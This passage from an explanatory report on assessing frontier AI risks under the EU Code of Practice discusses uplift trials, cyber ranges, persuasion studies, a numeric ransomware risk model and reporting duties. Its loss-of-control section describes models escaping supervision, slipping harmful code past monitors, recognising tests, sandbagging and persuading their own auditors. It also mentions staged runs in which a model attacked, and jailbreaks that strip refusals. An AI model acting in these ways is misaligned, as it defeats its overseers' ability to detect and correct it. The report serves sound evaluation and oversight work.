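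When 65 of these forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. A fivefold gain in beginners' success rate would therefore little more than double the original estimate, presumably because an attack also requires motive, materials and secrecy.

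As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a repeat. The forecasters expected a 7% success rate in the group with models if the repeat took place in 2026. That may be too low, because the newer models avoid many of the old mistakes.

### Choosing methods for biological risk

Low benchmark scores used to help rule out biological risk, but models now outscore experts, so providers can no longer use benchmarks that way. A provider can still use benchmarks to check whether a new model knows much more than the models in the last laboratory trial.

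In the METR post, a co-author of the trial proposes running such a trial about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the VCT, and took four people over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal is sensible for models on a provider's servers, where the provider can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. It doesn't work for models with public parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

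A repeat should also be larger, with about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 15%. Scoring the intermediate steps would give more information from fewer participants, though many people may complete the early steps and never finish.

The trial left out the safeguards, so red-teamers have to find out how much dangerous help the released product gives. Specialists have to judge its answers, and experts have to forecast how many people would try to cause harm.

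The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns trained biologists. They could recognise and correct wrong advice, so models may help them in ways that a trial with beginners would miss. The co-author warns that studying them will be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. A smaller gap lies between written questions and laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from routine experiments. This is closer to laboratory work but still doesn't test whether a person can carry out the next step.

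### Cyber offence

Cyberattacks also involve human adversaries but are much easier to study. On a cyber range, evaluators can safely let a model carry out the same attacks a criminal would. Police forces, insurers and security firms count past attacks, so forecasters have base rates and can check their predictions within a year or two.

A provider can therefore use benchmarks to test individual steps, cyber ranges to test whole attacks, and red-teaming to test safeguards, then take the number of attempts from past records. It can repeat the tests for every model, since a long run on a range may cost only a few hundred dollars.

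Even a cyber range with a response team doesn't show how thousands of companies will change their habits once attacks get faster. Suppose half of all companies fix a newly published flaw within ten days, and half of the rest fix it in every ten days after that. A criminal who needs 20 days to prepare an attack will find a quarter of the companies still vulnerable. If a model cuts the preparation to two days, the criminal will find 87% still vulnerable.

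To bring this back to a quarter, companies would have to repair flaws ten times as fast. They may achieve part of that speedup, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. A provider should therefore collect data on repair times along with its test results, and repeat the estimate as attackers and defenders adopt better tools. Records from before such tools existed will be of little use in predicting which side gains more.

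### Loss of control

In a loss-of-control scenario, the adversary may be the model itself. Evaluators can safely test many of the capabilities it would need, for example by asking it to copy itself to another machine inside a closed network. Staged situations and ordinary work are the only settings where they can observe its propensity to use them. There are few past cases, and the closest, such as the attack on Hugging Face, arose during tests.

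Capability tests give the strongest reassurance when models score low on them, since a model that can't escape supervision won't do so, whatever its tendencies. This argument gets weaker as models improve. A provider then has to show either that the model wouldn't try to escape or that the provider would stop it.

The second claim is easier to test. The provider tells the model to act as an attacker, for instance by hiding a harmful change in a program while another model and human reviewers inspect its work. This test red-teams the provider's own supervision and doesn't require guessing what goals the model would have.

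Suppose the reviewers catch 95% of such changes. An agent that could try 20 times without consequences would get at least one through 64% of the time. If the first detected attempt ends its access, its chance of ever succeeding is only 5%. The provider therefore needs to test its response to detected attempts as well as the detection rate. The calculation also assumes that the model tries its hardest when told to attack, which would be false if the model deliberately underperformed.

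Staged situations can reveal bad tendencies but can't prove that a model has none, since it may recognise the test. Monitoring agents in real work avoids most of this problem, and providers can start with the agents their own staff use. But ordinary tasks rarely give a model both a reason and an opportunity to resist control, so a clean record over a million tasks may mean only that no dangerous situation has come up. Forecasters have almost no past cases to count, so their estimates of this risk should have wide ranges.

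### Harmful manipulation

A benchmark can show whether a model writes persuasive text, but finding out whether that text changes anyone's mind requires human subjects. Researchers can study persuasion safely if they choose harmless topics and participants consent, but they can't test dangerous lies on voters who don't know they are being studied.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked with a model about something unrelated to politics.

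The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the experts. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and chose the topics themselves.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | Models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
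| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost to unrestricted models, which wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. They drew level only with a model that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

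The models seem to have been more persuasive because they made more factual claims. They made about 37 per conversation, and about 12 when restricted. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A provider should therefore measure a model's accuracy while it is trying to persuade, because a model that answers exam questions truthfully may be less truthful in an argument.

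The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked with a model gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference between the model and the canvassers is well established.

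Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

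These results show that current models can persuade people, but they are not yet evidence of harm to a whole society. If 5% of a population had one such conversation, average agreement would move by about 0.65 points at first and 0.1 points after several months. A campaign that talked to people every week might have a much larger effect, or the effect might level off. We can't tell which from a study of mostly single conversations on each topic. The participants were also paid volunteers who gave the conversation their attention for a quarter of an hour. In an election, a rival campaign would be talking to the same voters.

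A provider can combine persuasion experiments with red-teaming that tests whether the model will agree to run a deceptive campaign. It can then monitor whether customers attempt one, and use a population model to explore the effects of reach and competition. The main gap is evidence on the effects of repeated contact over months. Evidence is also lacking on high-stakes decision-makers, whom researchers can rarely recruit. These include the people who oversee AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned model could use persuasion on its own auditors, so persuasion experiments are also relevant to loss of control.

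### Harms that spread through society

Job losses and the concentration of power result from millions of decisions by employers, customers and governments. They usually involve no attacker and no single harmful answer, so tests of a model provide little evidence of these risks.

A model's score on a benchmark of accounting tasks doesn't show whether it will reduce or increase the number of bookkeeping jobs, because that also depends on how much demand grows. Suppose the model lets a bookkeeper do the same work in half the time. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper and customers buy 60% more of it, the number of jobs falls by 20%. If they buy 120% more, the number rises by 10%.

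Economic data are more informative. Researchers can survey firms about what they use models for and whether they have changed their hiring, and usage data can show which tasks people hand over. Employment statistics can then provide a first estimate of the effect of AI. If the number of bookkeepers falls by 6% in a year while employment in similar jobs that models can't do falls by 2%, the estimate is the difference of 4 percentage points. It is valid only if employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can also use population models to project what happens next, if they have checked the models against such data.

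Concentration of power is harder to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive models could contribute to it. Organisations with access to the best models could defeat rivals who lack them, and the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A persuasion experiment measures how persuasive a model is, but not who has access to it or how its supplier uses that control. To assess access and control, regulators need information on market shares, contracts and access rules.

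Even good data become available only after release, often years later, and it is difficult to attribute a change to one model when several companies' models contribute to it. A provider has data only on its own customers and can truthfully say that its latest model adds little to the total. Public authorities are better placed to combine usage data from several providers and compare the results with national statistics.

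The table shows what each method can contribute to each risk. Its sixth column covers evidence from people and records, because human trials, monitoring and statistics often matter as much as the four main methods.

| Risk | Benchmarking | Red-teaming | Simulation | Forecasting | People and records | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Growth in knowledge between trials | Whether safeguards withhold dangerous help | Exercises for the emergency response | Number of attempts, from expert judgement | Laboratory uplift trials | Newer models and trained users |
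| Cyber offence | Single steps of an attack | Whether safeguards stop criminals | Whole attacks on cyber ranges | Number of attacks, from past frequencies | Incident reports and repair times | How defenders adapt |
| Loss of control | Abilities needed to escape supervision | The provider's supervision, with the model as attacker | Propensity in staged situations | Very uncertain, with few cases to count | Monitoring of agents in real work | Behaviour when the model believes the stakes are real |
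| Harmful manipulation | Accuracy of claims | Willingness to run a deceptive campaign | Reach and rival campaigns | Number of campaigns that will use models | Persuasion experiments | Repeated contact over months |
| Society-wide harms | Very little | Very little | Population and market models | Speed of adoption | Surveys, usage data and employment statistics | Tracing the harm to one model |

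## Combining the results into an estimate and a decision

At the end of testing, the provider in the ransomware scenario has a benchmark score, a red-teamer's report, records from a cyber range and a forecast of how many groups will attack. Measure 3.3 of the Code requires the provider to combine such findings in a risk model that builds on its scenarios. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. Samwald and colleagues leave the format open, so a provider may give the probability as a percentage and the damages in euros, or rate the harm as unlikely but severe.

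### Six steps from a scenario to a number

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a six-step method for making such estimates numerically.

1. Choose a few scenarios, such as the ransomware attack, to represent the wider risk.
2. Build the model. Expected annual harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before.
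3. Estimate the risk without AI, using records of past attacks and expert review.
4. Pick indicators. The assessor assigns a benchmark to each factor and ranks its tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, the ranking follows the time that the fastest human team needed.
5. Ask experts what each score implies for each factor.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo calculation, which repeats the multiplication thousands of times with randomly drawn values.

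Estimating the risk without AI is hard because criminals publish little about themselves and many victims stay silent. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminal affiliates of the large ransomware operators and assumed that about 200 were groups of ten people. They estimated that the number of groups that fit the scenario was most likely 10, with a 90% range from 1 to 40, so the estimate was uncertain by a factor of 40 even before accounting for AI.

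They also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities with supporting reasons, after falsifying three of the probabilities and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is a good sign, although a planted error may be easier to spot than an honest one.

### The Delphi procedure

For the fifth step, the experts answer questions of this form: if a given benchmark task is the hardest that a model can solve more than nine times in ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to complete this step of the attack? Each expert considers about five tasks of increasing difficulty for each of ten factors, which makes about 50 estimates for a single scenario. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two values.

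Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone and writes down reasons. The group then meets online, where people with strong forecasting records question those reasons. Afterwards the experts revise their answers alone, and the organisers combine the revised answers.

The discussion can uncover misunderstandings. For instance, one expert may count every scan of a company's server as an attempt, while another counts only serious break-ins.

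The procedure takes up to a month of part-time work per scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part, so they used human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

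### The ransomware calculation

The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Damage per successful attack | €200,000 | €220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | €10 million | €27.7 million | 2.8 |

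Each factor rises by half or less, but the total nearly triples. A provider that looked only at the chance of success would see it rise by two percentage points and might call the increase negligible.

Each of these factors is a guess. Suppose that the true value of each probably lies between half and twice the figure in the table, and that the errors are independent. Some errors will then cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

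√(4 × (ln 2)²) = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 4, which gives a range from €7 million to €111 million. If all four guesses were wrong in the same direction, the factor would be 16.

A Monte Carlo calculation gives the same range, along with an average and the probability of very large losses. The computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If the ranges are 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale, the average result is about €40 million. This is higher than €27.7 million because doubling a factor adds more damage than halving it removes. The chance that expected annual damage exceeds €100 million is about 6% with AI and 0.3% without. AI thus makes expected damage above that level about 20 times as likely, although it does not quite triple the central estimate.

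The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than either total because it depends only on the four multipliers. If the police have missed half of the groups, both totals are too low by the same factor and the ratio stays at 2.8. If each multiplier is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the ratio lies roughly between 1.6 and 4.7.

Errors are seldom fully independent, since an expert who expects many new groups may also expect each to attack more often. Murray and colleagues preserve this link by drawing all the factors in each round from the same expert. However, their model assumes that a higher chance of success doesn't attract more attackers, though it probably would. The experts estimate average damage, so the results give little information about a rare attack that does a thousand times the usual harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

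### What the cyber study found

With the best models of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in two, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages even where their best guesses had hardly changed. The two declines are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

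Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value one third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult.

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, the human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk that was in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios use only simulated experts, so their totals may be too low, though nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

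None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor, although it is in the invented example. The study assumes that defenders don't respond and that attackers get around every safeguard. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as judging which kind of attack deserves attention first.

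### Numbers and false precision

A figure like €27.7 million has three significant digits, but guesses that may be wrong by a factor of two barely justify one. Readers may also remember the figure without remembering that it is based on guesses.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still better than words because events can prove them wrong. If assessors predict a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, they know they have to review their assessment, whereas almost any outcome would fit a prediction of a "significant" increase. Numbers also show where experts disagree, since when two people both expect a significant increase, one may mean 20% and the other 1,000%.

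Decision-makers can also compare a risk estimate with a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Failure rates are harder to estimate for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can calculate how often a power network will fail from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody can break a modern AI model down in this way.

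Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors choose broad bands, each spanning, for example, a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. In the ransomware scenario, the band from €10 million to €100 million would describe the uncertainty fairly well. But the estimate without AI falls in the same band, so a near tripling of the risk would not change the reported band. A provider can avoid this by reporting a wide range for the total and a separate ratio for the change.

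A verbal rating such as "moderate" rests on the same guesses as a number but makes them harder to find and dispute. Numerical estimates are worth the effort if the provider publishes the factors as well as their product and doesn't base the release decision on the product alone.

### Risk tiers and safety margins

To make that decision, the provider compares its findings with its risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues require providers to define the tiers by the model's capabilities, and allow them to add propensities or estimates of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, describes a possible tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches when it succeeds half the time at attack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours.

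Before developing such a model, the imaginary developer must protect its parameters against theft by most attackers. Before release, it must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough. A version of Claude Mythos Preview that finished a 20-hour simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts has probably already passed this tier, so a provider with such a model would need to define a higher one.

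A capability tier determines when the provider should strengthen its safeguards, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that, the provider can also set a limit on harm. For example, it might accept at most €100 million a year in additional damage from cyberattacks and judge that attacks like those in the scenario make up a tenth of the total. The limit for this scenario would then be €10 million a year. With unrestricted access, the model adds €17.7 million, which exceeds the limit. If red-teaming suggests that only one group in four would get past the safeguards, the added damage falls to about €4.4 million, which is within the limit.

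The provider must then leave a safety margin. The Code requires the provider to consider three sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have been wrong, and the safeguards may fail. For example, testers may have elicited too little of the model's ability, or similar assessments may have been too low in the past. With a margin of a factor of two, the provider treats €4.4 million as €8.9 million, which is still below the limit.

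Capability tiers need a margin as well. A developer using METR's example could act when its model solves four-hour tasks instead of waiting until it solves eight-hour ones. If the length of task that models can solve doubles every 89 days, the developer would have about three months to prepare.

A provider needs a reason for the size of its margin. A factor of two is defensible if its last three assessments underestimated the risk by up to half. It is not defensible if someone might publish a universal jailbreak next month, because every group could then use the model and the additional damage would return to €17.7 million. The provider should plan separately for that case. The Code also requires it to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, so it cannot approve several risks that are each just below their limits without considering their combined total.

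### When the methods disagree

Some conflicts between results disappear once the provider checks what each method measured. A model may exploit many flaws in a benchmark and still fail on a cyber range with active defenders. Similarly, models helped novices score highly on virology tests but gave them little measurable help in the laboratory. Because such results concern different steps, both belong in the risk model.

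If two results do concern the same step, the provider should check that each is valid before weighing them. The answers may have leaked, the harness may have limited the model's performance, the model may have recognised the test, or the automatic judge may have counted refusals as successes. Evaluators should check reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones, because a team that investigates only high scores will find reasons to lower them and will miss the faults that made other scores too low.

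The provider should not average the results that remain. In the two staged situations described earlier, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 0% of runs in OpenAI's test and 29.2% of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The average, 14.6%, describes neither situation, so it is more useful to report both rates and find out why they differ.

One confirmed success shows that something is possible, however many other attempts fail. If one tester gets working ransomware from a model and nine don't, the model can produce it, but the nine failures still help estimate how many criminals would manage the same.

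Often a disagreement remains that nobody can resolve before the decision. For example, the experts might infer a 7% chance of success from benchmark scores, while runs on a realistic cyber range suggest 12%. Using 12% instead of 7% raises expected damage from €27.7 million to €47.5 million, and the addition after safeguards from €4.4 million to €9.4 million. Applying the margin of two doubles that addition to almost €19 million, well above the limit.

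The original margin would not have covered the other estimate. To keep 7% as its central figure, the provider would have to widen the margin to a factor of more than four, which leads to the same decision. It should then restrict the model while it runs the test most likely to settle the question, such as more attempts on the range with defences like those of the target companies. If both estimates had led to the same decision, the money for this test would be better spent on reducing another uncertainty.

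### What the provider must report

The provider explains its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still send an interim report without delay explaining why the risks are acceptable.

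Samwald and colleagues list what the full report contains, including:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the risk estimates, and a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with the scoring, the elicitation and any human comparison
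- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- available reports from independent evaluators, or the reasons for not using any
- how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The conditions in the second item are especially valuable because they commit the provider in advance to updating the report if any of them is met. In the ransomware scenario, they would include the publication of a universal jailbreak and evidence that more than one group in four gets past the safeguards.

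Five samples give officials an impression of an evaluation but are too few to audit it. If the model cheated in a tenth of the runs, five random samples would include at least one of those runs only 41% of the time. With 30 samples, the chance is 96%. The Office can ask for more samples, and should do so whenever a decision depends heavily on one test. The provider must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if that run is not in the random sample.

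### Correcting the estimate after release

After release, the provider can collect evidence that no test could supply. The Code suggests gathering user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. The provider must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The provider normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

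With a numerical estimate, the provider knows what to look for. The invented figures imply 50 successful attacks a year without AI, about 69 if the safeguards stop three in four groups from getting help, and 126 if they stop none. If half of the victims report the attack, the authorities should receive about 12, 17 or 32 reports respectively in the first six months. A count of 32 would be strong evidence that the safeguards are failing or that another factor in the estimate is too low. But chance can easily move such counts by four or five, so six months of data could hardly distinguish a small effect from none.

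The factors need checking separately, because errors in two of them can cancel out. The provider's records show how many accounts try to get help with ransomware and how many succeed. Police and insurers can supply the number of ransomware groups and the damage per attack. Criminals may also be using a competitor's model, so a rise in attacks doesn't by itself prove that the provider's model caused it.

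A provider must normally send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It must update the report earlier if a serious incident or near miss occurs, if the model gains new abilities or tools, or if new findings undermine the external validity of its tests. If the provider makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

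Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report even a suspected link if it is reasonably likely. The provider in the ransomware scenario would therefore have to report a serious breach before it could be sure that its model had helped the group. It would correct the account in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

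## Gathering evidence with little compute and few experts

A company with thirty employees that releases a powerful model has to answer the same questions about ransomware and biological weapons as a company with thousands. But it may have only two engineers available for testing, no biologist, and no money for laboratory trials. It has to decide which evidence to gather first and what it can responsibly claim without the rest.

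### Who the smaller developers are

Few companies have to carry out the full assessment. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations.

Even the smallest of these companies needs millions of dollars for computing. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so the group may grow unless the Commission raises the threshold.

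A company can also join the group by modifying someone else's model, but under the European Commission's guidelines it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate that figure for a covered model, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The rule therefore exempts thousands of small firms, but it also misses some dangerous changes, such as removing a model's trained refusals, which takes very little computation.

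A developer whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. This gives the developer an incentive to test weakly, because weak testing produces low scores, which help its case. The Commission should therefore ask how hard the developer tried to get high scores.

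According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the German company Aleph Alpha has signed the Code, as has Mistral AI, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not. Aleph Alpha could have signed without having a covered model, because two of the Code's three chapters apply to all general-purpose models.

### Where the money goes

Developers spend money on computing time, software engineering, domain experts, human participants and secure access to the model. Computing time is the easiest to price. Epoch AI caps spending at $300 per problem for each model on FrontierMath Erdős, its benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems, so a full run costs at most $20,400.

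The cost of testing AI agents varies widely. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, research and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single run of GAIA, one of these benchmarks, costs between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. A run of PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, costs about $9,500.

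These prices are mostly for one attempt at each task. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. None of its nine benchmarks covers cyberattacks or biology, so a developer would have to pay for those tests as well.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest leading models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18. If an evaluation costs $20,000 today, reaching the same score next year would cost $2,000 to $4,000, but testing next year's best model could cost $60,000 to $360,000. A small developer benefits from falling prices while its model trails the frontier, but faces rising prices if it catches up.

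Engineering can cost more than computing. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built their shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. At an assumed $100 an hour, that week costs $4,000, more than the most expensive GAIA run. Running the tasks one after another could also take weeks, but their software spreads them over hundreds of virtual machines and finishes in hours.

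Experts and participants are harder to replace with software. The laboratory trial with beginners cost $1.9 million, and Murray and colleagues found few cybersecurity experts willing to take part in their study. A small developer competes for the same people and usually can't offer as much.

Secure access is a less visible requirement. Evaluators need to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version a criminal would most want to steal, so the developer has to provide isolated machines and control who can log in.

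### Why a thin budget makes a model look safe

A small sample can make the score on a capability test too high or too low, but most ways of saving money on a test, such as giving the model less time, fewer attempts or simpler tools, lower the score. If evaluators report the score without explaining these limits, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

In Epoch AI's official run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and Astra solved three more. These three successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384, so a $300 limit would have stopped them all. All attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run.

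Even that sum didn't show that the other problems were out of reach. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI hadn't tested some of those systems, so the comparison doesn't measure Astra's hidden ability. It does show that a 3% score at $300 per problem is a poor guide to what a richer organisation could achieve.

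Attackers have limited resources too, so evaluators should base their own limit on what the attacker in the scenario would have. If they can't match that, they should report how far they fell short.

Making too few attempts has a similar effect. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the simulated company network, a team with the budget for only three runs has a 34% chance of seeing no success. A developer of a customer service agent may want to know which tasks the model solves every time, but a team assessing misuse needs to know which tasks it can solve at least once, and more attempts can only raise the number of those tasks.

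Cheap software can also hide a model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that the software around an agent can fail without warning, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The website of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the team replaced its original agent software with software that used Anthropic's Claude Code. The team also corrected some grading errors, and then declared the benchmark solved.

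Keeping the same budget each year can also hide progress. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement over time with higher spending on running the models. An evaluator with a fixed budget would have seen scores rise at about half the rate. The effect was much smaller on their mathematics and programming benchmarks.

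Spending more doesn't guarantee a better test. In one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. A team with $2,000 will often learn more from trying several set-ups than from running one expensively.

### What the Code asks for and what it concedes

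The Code expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list a relevant doctorate or publications, experience developing a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in the field as signs of a qualified evaluator. They suggest a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, which covers design, debugging and analysis as well as the runs. Teams must also have enough computing time for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

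A provider may go ahead without independent outside evaluators if it searches for them early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is fair to a small developer whom busy experts turn down, but a company that doesn't want outside evaluators could offer a fee too low for anyone to accept. The AI Office should therefore ask what the provider offered to pay.

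Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, get some concessions, but none that lower the standard of the tests themselves. They may give less detail in their Model Reports to the extent their size makes this necessary, and the Act allows exemptions from some reporting duties. They can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and with monitoring after release, but the Code does not require the Office to provide it.

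Some provisions that apply to every provider may save a small provider more money. A provider doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model. It may also use a less advanced method that can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model can't write working code at all, the provider doesn't need a cyber range to show that it can't attack a network on its own.

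The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if at least one model with public parameters is more capable, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can download. This could save a developer well behind the frontier a lot of money, but the developer has to show that its model is less capable, including in the dangerous abilities.

### Testing the "similarly safe" route

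The "similarly safe or safer" exemption saves the most compute and expert time. It lets a provider do without outside evaluators if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher than an earlier one on light benchmarks. The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

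The date is a weak point. OpenAI's o3, which outscored most virologists in their own specialties, came out in April 2025. Such a model could serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, unless its provider admits there are grounds for concern.

New companies can't use the route as easily as established ones, which have earlier models of their own to choose from as references. A provider counts as knowing enough about its own models, but it meets that standard for another company's model only if it has the parameters and everything else it would need for a full assessment. Public parameters alone may not be enough, so a start-up releasing its first model may have no reference.

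A new model can also easily pass the benchmark comparison by luck if the benchmark is small. Suppose the old model can solve 50% of a certain kind of task and the new model 55%. The new model would still score no higher than the old one about one time in four on 100 tasks, and about one time in 80 on 1,000 tasks. Samwald and colleagues ask for a wide safety margin to cover measurement error. A provider can meet this request by showing that even the largest plausible difference would be harmless, and should not treat an unclear difference as proof that the models are equal.

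The strict rule can also cause the opposite error, in which a new model fails even though it is no more able than the old one. If two models are equally able, each will score higher about half of the time, so the new one would pass four independent benchmarks only about one time in 16. Providers therefore need the Code's allowance for a "negligible margin of error", but the size of that margin largely determines which models pass.

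The exemption also seems to allow the gradual build-up of risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about, because the text doesn't clearly prohibit a provider from using each new model as the reference for the next. A careful provider would always compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators examined.

Models with equal ability can also pose different risks. A modified model may know as much about viruses as the original but answer questions that the original refused. The provider must consider known differences in safeguards, but a light knowledge benchmark won't reveal unknown ones, so the provider should add a short red-teaming exercise. It should also run both models with the best tools now available, since the original's score may date from when agents were less capable.

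### A procedure for a small team

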